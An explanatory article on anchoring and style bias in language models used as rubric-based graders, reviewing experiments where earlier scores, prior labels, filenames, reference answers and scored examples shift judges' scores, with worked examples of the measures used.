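# Anchoring and style bias when language models grade against a rubric

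## How a language model grades against a rubric, and when an influence is a bias

LLM-as-a-judge means prompting a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, to evaluate an answer written by a person or another model. AI developers use such judges to compare models and to filter a model's output before a user sees it, and education platforms use them to grade student work. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes their appeal to the weaknesses of two older methods. Expert graders consider context, but they are expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text, are cheap but do not measure most of what separates a good story from a bad one.

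A judge often works from a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means. The score should depend on how well the answer meets those criteria, but other things affect it too. In anchoring, a number elsewhere in the prompt, such as a score from an earlier round, can pull the new score towards it. In style bias, formatting, tone or grammar that the rubric does not cover can raise or lower the score of an answer whose content stays the same.

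### A scoring prompt, part by part

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single answer on a fixed scale without comparing it to another. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt for this, adapted from Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading.

The prompt opens with a task description, which tells the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a marker, then a whole number from 1 to 5, and nothing else. This fixed format lets a script pick out the score. A reference answer comes next, labeled with a score of 5. It is optional, and the baseline condition in the experiments of Li and colleagues leaves it out. The rubric follows, with one criterion and a one-line description of an answer at each of the five scores. The original instruction and the answer to be graded come after the rubric. The prompt ends with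 the word "Feedback", and the model continues from there.

The scale and output format vary between studies. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4.0, and its judge returns a small structured record with a score, an accept-or-reject flag and a reason.

Gu and colleagues write the grading procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the answer under evaluation, C is everything around it in the prompt, ⊕ means that the two go into the model together, and P is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, from which the evaluation E comes. The model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. The rubric, the reference answer, a leftover score from last week and the slang in the answer are all part of that text, and nothing in the setup separates out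 the parts that should count. This makes anchoring and style bias possible but does not explain them, and Li and colleagues say that the causes of the shifts they measured remain open.

Pairwise comparison puts two answers in the prompt and has the judge pick the better one. Some versions force a choice, while others allow a tie or distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families a pairwise and a pointwise prompt for the same task. When the researchers had matched two answers in quality, the models gave them identical pointwise scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, but declared a pairwise tie in only 2% to 7%. When the researchers made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the preference flipped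 in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and about 9% of pointwise ones.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar gap with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They kept picking winners between answers whose average pointwise scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Gu and colleagues cite work in which pairwise comparison agrees better with human judgments than scoring does, presumably because small real differences are easier to see side by side. Small irrelevant differences are also easier to see that way, so a style effect from a pairwise study is a poor guide to the size of the effect in rubric scoring.

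### When an influence is a bias

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number has no bearing on the United Nations, so the 20-point gap is an error. Kapetanovic and colleagues start from this experiment and replace the wheel's number with an earlier score.

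For style bias, consider a worked algebra answer from Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. The student subtracts 5 from both sides, gets 2x = 8, and finishes with "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". The steps are right and so is the result. The grading prompt covered correctness only and told the judge in so many words not to penalise informal language. If this answer scores lower than the same steps in textbook English, the slang has cost marks that the rubric did not put at stake. (The judges in that study mostly let slang pass in mathematics. They penalised it in essays.)

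Tripathi and colleagues give the general form. Let x be the question, y an answer, p the criterion the judge must apply, and R(y | x, p) the judge's evaluation. Take a feature f that has nothing to do with p, and let y_f be the answer after someone adds that feature. The judge is biased by f when

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f).

The second half of the definition, which matters most, requires the two versions to be equally good by the rubric's own criterion, and somebody has to establish that they are. The definition also covers anchoring, except that the answer stays fixed and an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. In both cases, the comparison is between two scores from the same judge. Li and colleagues instead formally define bias as a difference between the score under a changed prompt and a "golden" score given by humans or a stronger model. That would count any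 ordinary mistake as bias. Their stability measures, which compare the changed prompt with the unchanged one, come closer to what the word should mean.

It can be hard to tell whether an influence is irrelevant, and an earlier score is the most difficult case. If a competent colleague gave an essay a 2, that score is evidence about the essay, and a second marker can reasonably give it some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate when individual ratings were noisy. In their own experiment, they drew the earlier scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the answer, but the prompt presented them as genuine and the judge had no way of knowing otherwise. A shift under those conditions shows that the second score is not independent of the first, but it doesn't show that the judge weighed the evidence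 foolishly. Independence is often what matters to someone running a pipeline, because a second score meant to check the first is a weaker check than it appears if the first has influenced it.

Reference answers, by contrast, are meant to influence the score. With GPT-4o as judge, Li and colleagues found that adding a reference answer labelled 5 changed about 46% of the scores on BiGGen Bench, a set of model responses that human annotators had also graded. The scores given with that reference also correlated better with the human scores. So the judge was using the reference as intended, and a large change in scores doesn't prove bias. But if the same reference text lowered scores when labelled 2, the label would be acting as an anchor.

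Formatting's influence on a score may or may not be a bias, depending on the rubric. In one of the datasets that Tripathi and colleagues built, the criterion is whether an answer follows instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs with bullet points in one of them, so an answer without bullets deserves a lower score. Under a rubric that covers only factual accuracy, the same bullets should earn no credit. Many real rubrics contain a word like "clarity", and how much a tidy layout should earn is then a matter of opinion.

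It is also difficult to change only one feature of an answer. Gu and colleagues point out that lengthening an answer may also alter its style, fluency and coherence. Bad grammar can make an argument harder to follow, so a lower score for the argument is then partly fair. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem for their formatting instructions, since a program can check whether a text has three paragraphs. No such check exists for open-ended answers, so the claim that a rewrite preserved the content depends on the judgment of whoever compared the versions.

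### Measuring the change

This invented example shows what the common measures detect. A judge scores ten answers from 1 to 5, and an answer passes at 4 or above. The judge then rescores them with a low earlier score in the prompt. The last two rows of the table show other ways the scores could have changed.

| Condition | Scores of answers 1 to 10 | Mean | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4, 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3, 4, 5, 3 | 3.7 | 6 |
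| Low earlier score shown | 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Two opposite flips | 3, 4, 4, 5, 2, 4, 3, 4, 5, 3 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Every score one lower | 3, 3, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

The signed shift is the mean score under the changed condition minus the mean at baseline. With the low earlier score it is 3.4 − 3.7 = −0.3, so scores fell on average. Jadhav and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a penalty is positive in their results. The flip rate is the share of answers whose score changed. Three of the ten answers (2, 4 and 8) changed, so it is 30%. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. It is also 0.3 here, because all three scores fell by one point.

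The shift is only three tenths of a point, but a third of the passing answers now fail. Answers 2 and 8 dropped from 4 to 3, which is below the pass mark, while answer 4 dropped from 5 to 4 and still passes. How much a shift changes pass/fail decisions depends on how many answers only just pass.

In the third row, answer 1 falls from 4 to 3 and answer 3 rises from 3 to 4. The signed shift is zero and six answers still pass, but answer 3 now passes instead of answer 1. The flip rate of 20% and the mean absolute deviation of 0.2 reflect this change. A study that reports only an average shift can therefore miss an influence that raises some scores and lowers others.

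Cohen's d expresses a shift in units of spread, so that results on a five-point scale and a ten-point scale can stand side by side. Kapetanovic and colleagues use the usual formula:

d = (mean under the change − mean at baseline) / √((variance under the change + variance at baseline) / 2)

For the low earlier score, the variances are 0.71 and 0.90, and d is about −0.33. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A second version of d divides by the spread of the ten individual changes instead, and gives −0.62 on the same data. Jadhav and colleagues do not print their formula, but their figures fit this second version, because a paired test would give their reported p = .010 for a d of 0.64 over 20 essays. A d from their study is therefore not directly comparable with one from Kapetanovic and colleagues. Either version of d also grows when the test answers are all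 alike, because there is less spread to divide by.

Researchers often report the correlation with human scores as well. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for rank order. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every score changes neither coefficient. In the fourth row, every score is one point lower and four of the six passing answers fail, but the correlation with any set of human scores is the same as at baseline. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found this pattern on a large scale. Twelve judges, including several versions of Claude, graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000.

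A flip rate includes some changes that the anchor or the style didn't cause, because a judge may score the same input differently from one run to the next. How often this happens depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of three judges on a set of chat questions, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan ran each pairwise comparison 50 times and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. He deliberately picked close pairs and shuffled the order of the two answers, so order may account for some of that figure.

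Given that background, the 30% in the example could be mostly noise. All three flips went down, which is slightly stronger evidence, but if up and down were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight. A real test needs more answers and a count of how many scores change when the judge reruns the same prompt.

Averaging over repeated runs removes this noise but not any consistent shift in the scores. In Sunkavalli's data, one or two calls per essay were enough for a judge's scores to agree well across runs. Even with three calls, its scores were further from the human marks than a second trained marker's were on three of the four sets of English essays.

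## Experiments that show the judge an earlier score

An earlier score left in the prompt could consistently shift a judge's scores. This usually happens in pipelines that revise text in rounds. A judge fails a draft, a model rewrites it, and the next prompt to the judge still includes the old score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether including the old score changes the new one.

### Eight judges and a random earlier score

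The judges were GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek-R1, and five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They scored one fixed answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for competent but unexceptional answers and regenerated any that were uniformly excellent or poor.

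Each judge scored each answer under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second prompt added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third kept that notice and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "Prior score" line with a random value between 0 and 3.99. The pass mark was 4.0, so the prior score was always a fail. The researchers chose that range because an answer that passes is not normally resubmitted.

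Kapetanovic and colleagues ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, and 185,271 of the 192,000 calls returned a usable score. The experiment is smaller than that figure suggests, because a hundred calls on one answer give a precise average score for that answer but cannot show how the judge would treat a different one. They therefore computed one shift per task and resampled the 20 tasks to get their intervals. The table gives the shift from the baseline to the third condition.

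| Judge | Mean shift (0 to 5 scale) | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.91 |
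| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest shift and by far the widest interval, so the size of its shift varied a lot from task to task. GPT-4.1's scores fell by less, but much more evenly. Larger or more expensive judges were not immune. The two best-known commercial models shifted most, and within the Llama family the smallest model's scores shifted while the middle one's did not.

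The change in pass rate, which depends on how many scores are near 4.0, did not closely match the size of the shift. Gemma-2-9B's pass rate fell almost six points with a shift of 0.07, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell three points with a shift of 0.25. The two rises at the bottom of the table are within the uncertainty.

Scores for code review shifted little, by a mean of −0.047 across the eight judges, compared with −0.282 for creative writing, −0.322 for summarization and −0.338 for factual questions. Factual questions had the largest shift even though a judge can check facts as well as code, so checkability alone doesn't explain the small shift for code review. Each category had only five answers, so the gap may partly reflect those particular answers. Temperature made no consistent difference.

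A ceiling effect may add to the fall in scores for some answers, but it can't account for the fall as a whole. An answer that already scores close to 5 has little room to rise, so anything that disturbs the judge will lower the average. But Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the score also fell in 50 of the 60 pairs of judge and task with a baseline mean between 3.0 and 4.5, and the mean shift was −0.227, close to the average of −0.247 over all pairs. Changes appeared bigger near the top of the scale in the raw data, but after adjustment for judge and task type, their size had almost no relation to the distance from 5.

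### Whether the value of the earlier score matters

If the new score moves towards the earlier one, it should be lower when the earlier score is 1.0 than when it is 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, on one creative-writing answer that they chose because it showed a strong effect. The mean score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision notice alone, and 4.358 with the attempt number and an earlier score.

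OpenAI's interface also returns the probabilities GPT-4.1 gives to the alternatives at each position in its output, so the researchers could see how likely each digit was to begin the score. At baseline, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With an earlier score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to 1.000 to three decimal places. The researchers tried earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and the probability of "4" changed by only about 0.0002 for each point. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, because the presence of the metadata lowers the score while the value in it has little effect.

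This evidence is incomplete because the probe covers only the digit before the decimal point, and a mean of 4.358 shows that GPT-4.1 was writing decimals. Scores of 4.1 and 4.9 both begin with "4", so the decimals could have followed the earlier score while the probability of the first digit stayed flat.

On a different answer, a summary about relativity, the researchers measured how the new score changed with the earlier one, and the earlier score's value did matter. GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 4.245 at baseline to 3.817 when it was shown an earlier score. Within that second condition, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.267, a difference of 0.77 points between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. A straight line with that slope runs from about 3.42 to about 4.20, so an earlier score of 3.9 would have left the new score close to baseline and above the pass mark, while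 an earlier score of 1.0 would have failed the same summary by a wide margin.

GPT-4.1 showed a flat response on one answer and a steep one on another, and two answers are too few to show which is typical. The probes on Llama models add little evidence. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell by 0.120, almost regardless of the earlier score's value. The two larger Llama models' scores hardly changed, and a judge that ignores the metadata will show a flat slope for that reason alone. The main experiment drew earlier scores from the whole range for all 20 answers, so its data could show how common each pattern is, but Kapetanovic and colleagues report slopes only for the answers they selected.

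### Wrong labels in compliance data

A second experiment used categories instead of scores and checked the results against human labels. People had sorted 441 samples from a system that screens messaging campaigns into three categories: compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged the same samples again.

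Of the 222 samples that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% (48 samples) when it saw no earlier label and 22.97% with a revision notice. It corrected 11.26% (25 samples) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. Even without seeing the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake in about two thirds of cases. When it saw the label, it did so in 81.53%.

For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier judgment. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label, it gave 17 (10.18%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%) the wrong label shown in the prompt.

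Every earlier label in this experiment was wrong, so deferring to it could only lower accuracy. In live use, about half of this classifier's labels would have been right, and deferring to those would have raised accuracy by an amount the experiment did not measure. This limits what an operator can conclude about overall accuracy from the 219 samples. It matters less for the 222 errors, where GPT-4.1 caught roughly half as many when it was shown the classifier's label.

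### A pull towards the number or a penalty for rejection

Two things could explain the fall in scores. One is anchoring in the usual sense, where the judge gives a score closer to the one it was shown. The other is that the judge marks the work down because the prompt reveals that somebody has already failed it, perhaps more than once. Both explanations predict a fall because every earlier score was below the pass mark and the answers were fairly good.

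The second account describes an inference that a sensible human examiner might make, since fourth attempts are generally weaker than first attempts that pass. But the inference is less reliable than it first looks, because the old score belongs to an earlier draft and revision is meant to fix that draft's faults. In this experiment the inference was also false, because the answers had never been revised.

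On the creative-writing answer, the revision notice alone, without any number, lowered GPT-4.1's score from 5.00 to 4.80, almost a third of the total drop. The rest could come from the earlier score, the attempt number, or both. Kapetanovic and colleagues say they cannot separate the two without a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number.

The slope on the relativity summary rules out a fixed penalty for rejection, at least for that answer, but not a graded one. A judge that treated the old score as evidence would mark the answer down further for a 1.0 than for a 3.9. Both processes seem to have been at work, because telling the judge to disregard the metadata removed the slope on this answer but not the overall drop.

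The compliance data favour a pull towards the value shown over a general suspicion of rejected work. GPT-4.1's agreement with whichever wrong label the researchers happened to draw rose from 11.42% to 18.72%, and general suspicion would not steer it to that particular label. However, assigning categories is a different task from scoring, and a judge can adopt an earlier category as its complete answer.

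Showing the judge a high earlier score would best distinguish a pull towards that number from a penalty for rejection. The pull should raise a score that would otherwise be lower than the number shown, while the penalty should never raise a score. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) comes close to this test. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 98 research papers in the health professions, which specialists had graded from 1 to 4 for a university's internal assessment. In one experiment, the prompt supplied each of the four possible scores in turn as guidance, and the final score correlated at 0.32 with the supplied one.

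The judge's score matched the guidance exactly in 31.89% of cases. A judge that ignored the guidance would still match it 25% of the time in a sweep that uses all four values equally often, so the correlation is better evidence that the guidance had some influence.

In another experiment, Preiss and Yang included the specialists' own score in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had scored 68 cases too low without guidance, and 31 of these rose to the correct grade. Of the 82 cases it had scored too high, 38 fell to the correct grade. A few of these would have changed on a rerun anyway, and the model was presumably meant to follow the guidance, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly an incidental number influences a judge. It does show that a supplied score can move a judge upwards about as readily as downwards, and that scores in the prompt can influence Llama-3.1-8B, the only judge with no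 clear shift in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment.

The written reviews also changed. When Llama-3.1-8B raised its score to the correct grade, the share of its sentences about the paper's strengths minus the share about its weaknesses rose by a median of 0.125. When the score stayed too low despite the guidance, this difference rose by only 0.022. Someone who read the judge's reasons to check its independence would therefore find reasons that fit the supplied score.

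### Anchoring inside the network

Outside grading, researchers have tested numbers that carry no verdict at all. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 estimation questions of two kinds. Sixty follow the wheel-of-fortune pattern: the model first says whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, for example, and then estimates it. For these the researchers measured the pull with an index that psychologists use:

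A = |(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Human subjects typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The other 40 questions follow a sentence with an unrelated number, such as the number where a slot machine stopped.

The share of questions that showed a clear effect ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to about 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. It was 27.3% for GPT-4o and 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison question affected GPT-4o's answers on 36.7% of items, and the unrelated number affected them on 12.8%. An earlier score in a grading prompt is more like the comparison question, because the prompt ties the number to what is being judged. The measure for unrelated numbers is the relative size of the change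 in either direction, so some of those cases may be something other than anchoring.

Huang and colleagues then asked where in the network the influence arises. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer updates an internal state for every word. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the whole prompt and record all the internal states.
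2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to chosen words, such as the anchor, which changes the model's output.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean state of a single word at a single layer.

If the output then moves back towards the clean run, that state carried information the answer depended on. The score for each word and layer is

ΔD = D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_restored),

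where P is the model's probability distribution over its next output and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the stack, chiefly in the attention modules, which carry information from one word to another. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow: it acts early, while the model is assembling words into basic meanings.

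That conclusion rests on ten questions and one model, and the model is again Llama-3.1-8B. The measure also registers any dependence of the output on a word, whether or not the output moves towards the anchor. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, dealt with both problems. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine options, among them the correct value, a low anchor and a high one. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and in the control prompt a string of X's of the same length took the number's place. They then tracked

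m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option),

in which a logit is the model's raw score for an option before conversion to a probability. A fall in m means that the anchor has gained ground on the correct answer.

Owusu and colleagues found that low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it in all four models they tried. The shifts were −14% and +20% of the range of options for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and −6% and +2% for instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They then ranked the connections between each network's components by how much they contributed to the change in m. The important connections started in early layers in the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. The early start therefore looks specific to Llama and isn't a general feature of anchoring. Within each model, low and high anchors shared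 about two thirds of their most important connections, which suggests that one mechanism works in both directions.

A number from a slot machine is not a judgment of anything, so a penalty for rejection cannot explain these results. Numbers themselves can shift the answers language models give. How much of the fall in grades comes from this effect is unknown, but Qwen2.5-7B did move more than Llama-3.1-8B in both the estimation tasks and the grading experiment.

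### Labels on the text, with newer judges

Information about where an answer comes from can also change its score, even when the prompt contains no earlier score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answer twice, once alone and once with statements from six named people who had discussed the question. With the statements, some judges raised their ratings and others lowered them. Extra context therefore doesn't always lower scores, and the consistent fall that Kapetanovic and colleagues saw is probably due in part to their context always being unfavorable.

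The judges in the earlier-score experiment all date from 2025 or before. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used three much newer ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov gave each of four documents of his own, which had never been online, six filenames. One was neutral, two named a person (Sergey or Chen), and three named a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). The judges rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, with no rubric and no explanation. He collected 152 ratings for every combination of judge, document and filename, or 10,944 in total.

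The average effects were small, at 1% to 2% of the scale. Compared with the neutral and Sergey filenames, a chatbot's name lowered the score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Scores from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 8% and 14% of their scale when those models were shown a failing score. The comparison is rough because a filename is a much weaker hint than a failing score, and Popov's results can't show whether an earlier score would shift the newer models' scores.

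The effects on some single documents were larger than the averages. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a sample exam answer, the filename containing "Claude" scored 0.75 points higher than the filenames with its rivals' names. It scored 0.56 points lower than them on a chapter from a popular book and 0.49 lower on an overview of junior chess in Wales. Gemini 4 Argon rated "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on the exam answer and 0.35 below on the book chapter, and the average difference over the four documents was only −0.05.

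Because the first study used only four documents, Popov ran a second on 90 texts that the three companies' models had written from 30 briefs. This time, all three judges scored texts with chatbot labels lower than texts with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. He then split the variation due to labels into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The constant part made up 64% of the total for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A fixed correction to Claude's scores would therefore remove little of the effect. The study also included a filename ending in "_v2", which is similar to a revision notice without a score, but none of his three registered hypotheses concerns its separate effect.

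The filename's effect also depended on how the text reached the judge. The service that Popov used strips the names of uploaded files, so he wrote the filename into the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then gave the exam answer a mean score of 3.56 with the neutral name and 4.25 with "Claude" in the name. He repeated the comparison in a setup where another Claude model started the judge and passed it the text, and the mean barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.58. When the judge in that setup opened the document as a file, the mean fell from 4.77 to 4.49.

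## Experiments that vary reference answers, scored examples and the score scale

A grading prompt can contain numbers other than an earlier score of the same answer, such as the score attached to a reference answer, the scores given to a few other people's answers, and the numbers of the rubric's levels. Li and colleagues began studying these numbers while using a judge to evaluate a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers changed.

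A scored example shows the judge how strictly to apply the scale, so it should affect some scores, and a change of that kind is not necessarily an error. It is hard to tell whether a judge has learned the scale or is repeating the number it has just seen.

### A full-mark reference answer

Li and colleagues tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 at temperature 0. The judges scored 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, which both have human scores. They also scored 320 answers each from MT Bench and Vicuna Bench, where GPT-4.1's scores stood in for human ones. The baseline prompt listed the rubric's levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, listing the levels from 5 to 1 or in random order, replacing the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or adding a reference answer labelled 5. The table gives the share of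 BiGGen Bench scores that differed from the baseline.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.63% | 24.21% | 28.56% | 46.22% | 31.04% |
| Levels in random order | 22.55% | 30.86% | 26.12% | 34.93% | 28.02% |
| Letters instead of digits | 18.17% | 19.86% | 25.11% | 30.54% | 25.36% |
| Roman numerals | 16.51% | 19.53% | 28.92% | 32.99% | 21.83% |
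| Reference answer labelled 5 | 45.54% | 38.99% | 37.59% | 36.48% | 35.40% |

For every judge except Qwen3-8B, the reference answer changed more scores than any layout change did. The flip rate counts both corrected scores and new mistakes, so this result does not show that the reference did the most harm.

Agreement with human scores is the better guide here, and the full-mark reference improved it. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's baseline scores and the human scores was 0.567 on BiGGen Bench and 0.553 on FLASK. It rose to 0.605 and 0.634 when Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full-mark reference and took the majority of three runs. The majority vote may account for part of that gain, but the full-mark reference also gave the best or nearly the best agreement on both datasets in their single-run comparison.

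Changing the layout altered many individual scores but had little effect on overall agreement. Random order changed 22.55% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly, to 0.595. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.567 to 0.575 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.509 to 0.481. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, based on differences like these. This evidence is weak because the differences are only a few hundredths, are reported without confidence intervals, and go in opposite directions for different judges.

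Li and colleagues also did not rerun the baseline prompt to see how many scores would change even with the same prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored BiGGen Bench answers twice with the same prompt at temperature 0, and 3% of scores changed with Gemma-4-31B and 19% with GPT-5 mini. Neither model is in the table, but an unknown part of each percentage there is ordinary variation between runs. The smaller percentages, such as GPT-4o's 16.51% for Roman numerals, are the most doubtful.

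### References with lower scores

The two datasets include only full-mark reference answers. To get weaker ones, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o write an answer that fit the rubric's description of each score from 1 to 4, and had the other model check the fit. They then put one of these answers into the prompt with its score.

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to the reference answer's score, so their scores moved towards 2 when the reference was worth 2. A full-mark reference did not seem to have the same effect. But DeepSeek-V3 already gave a 5 to more than half of the answers when it had no reference, so a shift towards 5 was harder to detect.

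The reference text and its score changed together, so it is unclear how much of this effect is anchoring. The reference worth 2 was a poor answer and the reference worth 4 was a fairly good one. A judge might copy the reference's score, or it might give the new answer a similar score because the two texts have a lot in common, in which case the number matters much less.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of a reference answer's score by keeping the text the same and changing only the score. They would label the text 2 in one prompt, label it 4 in another, and leave it unlabeled in a third. Any consistent difference between the scores the model gives would then come from the label. Li and colleagues did not include this comparison.

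Even if scores clearly fall when a good text is labelled 2, the cause would be uncertain. A judge that relies on the label should infer that the scale is strict and lower every score, but a simple pull towards the number would also lower scores. A fourth prompt could help separate these causes by using the digit for something other than a grade, for example by calling the text "reference document 2". The digit would then give no information about strictness, so a shift towards 2 would have to come from the number itself.

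### Scored examples and their order

Many grading systems show the judge several scored examples. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) tried this on 1,001 transcribed answers from interviews for university healthcare courses. Candidates described how they would console a grieving friend, for example, and human assessors scored each answer from 1 to 7 on criteria such as empathy. The judges were Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

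The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the question about the friend, agreement rose from 0.215 without examples to 0.363 with three examples, one each from near the bottom, the middle and the top of the human scores.

All the Llama models tended to score too high, and showing them only high-scoring examples reinforced this. Showing only low-scoring examples left them unable to tell good answers from very good ones. Picking the three examples most similar to the answer being graded also worked poorly. Because 85% of the human assessors' scores were 4, 5 or 6, these examples usually had similar scores and covered too little of the scale.

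With four or five examples, agreement fell again, and Huynh and colleagues noticed that the judge's scores were heavily biased towards the score of the last example. They report this as an observation and don't quantify the bias in the main text. A longer prompt could also lower agreement for other reasons, so the fall alone is weak evidence of anchoring.

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) has a better comparison, because it changed the order of the examples. The study used Llama 3.3 70B to grade German essays from Austrian school-leaving exams, with 101 exams in the full dataset. Austrian grades run from 1 (the best) to 5 (a fail). Before grading the student's work, the model guessed the grade of each reference text in turn and saw the correct grade after each guess.

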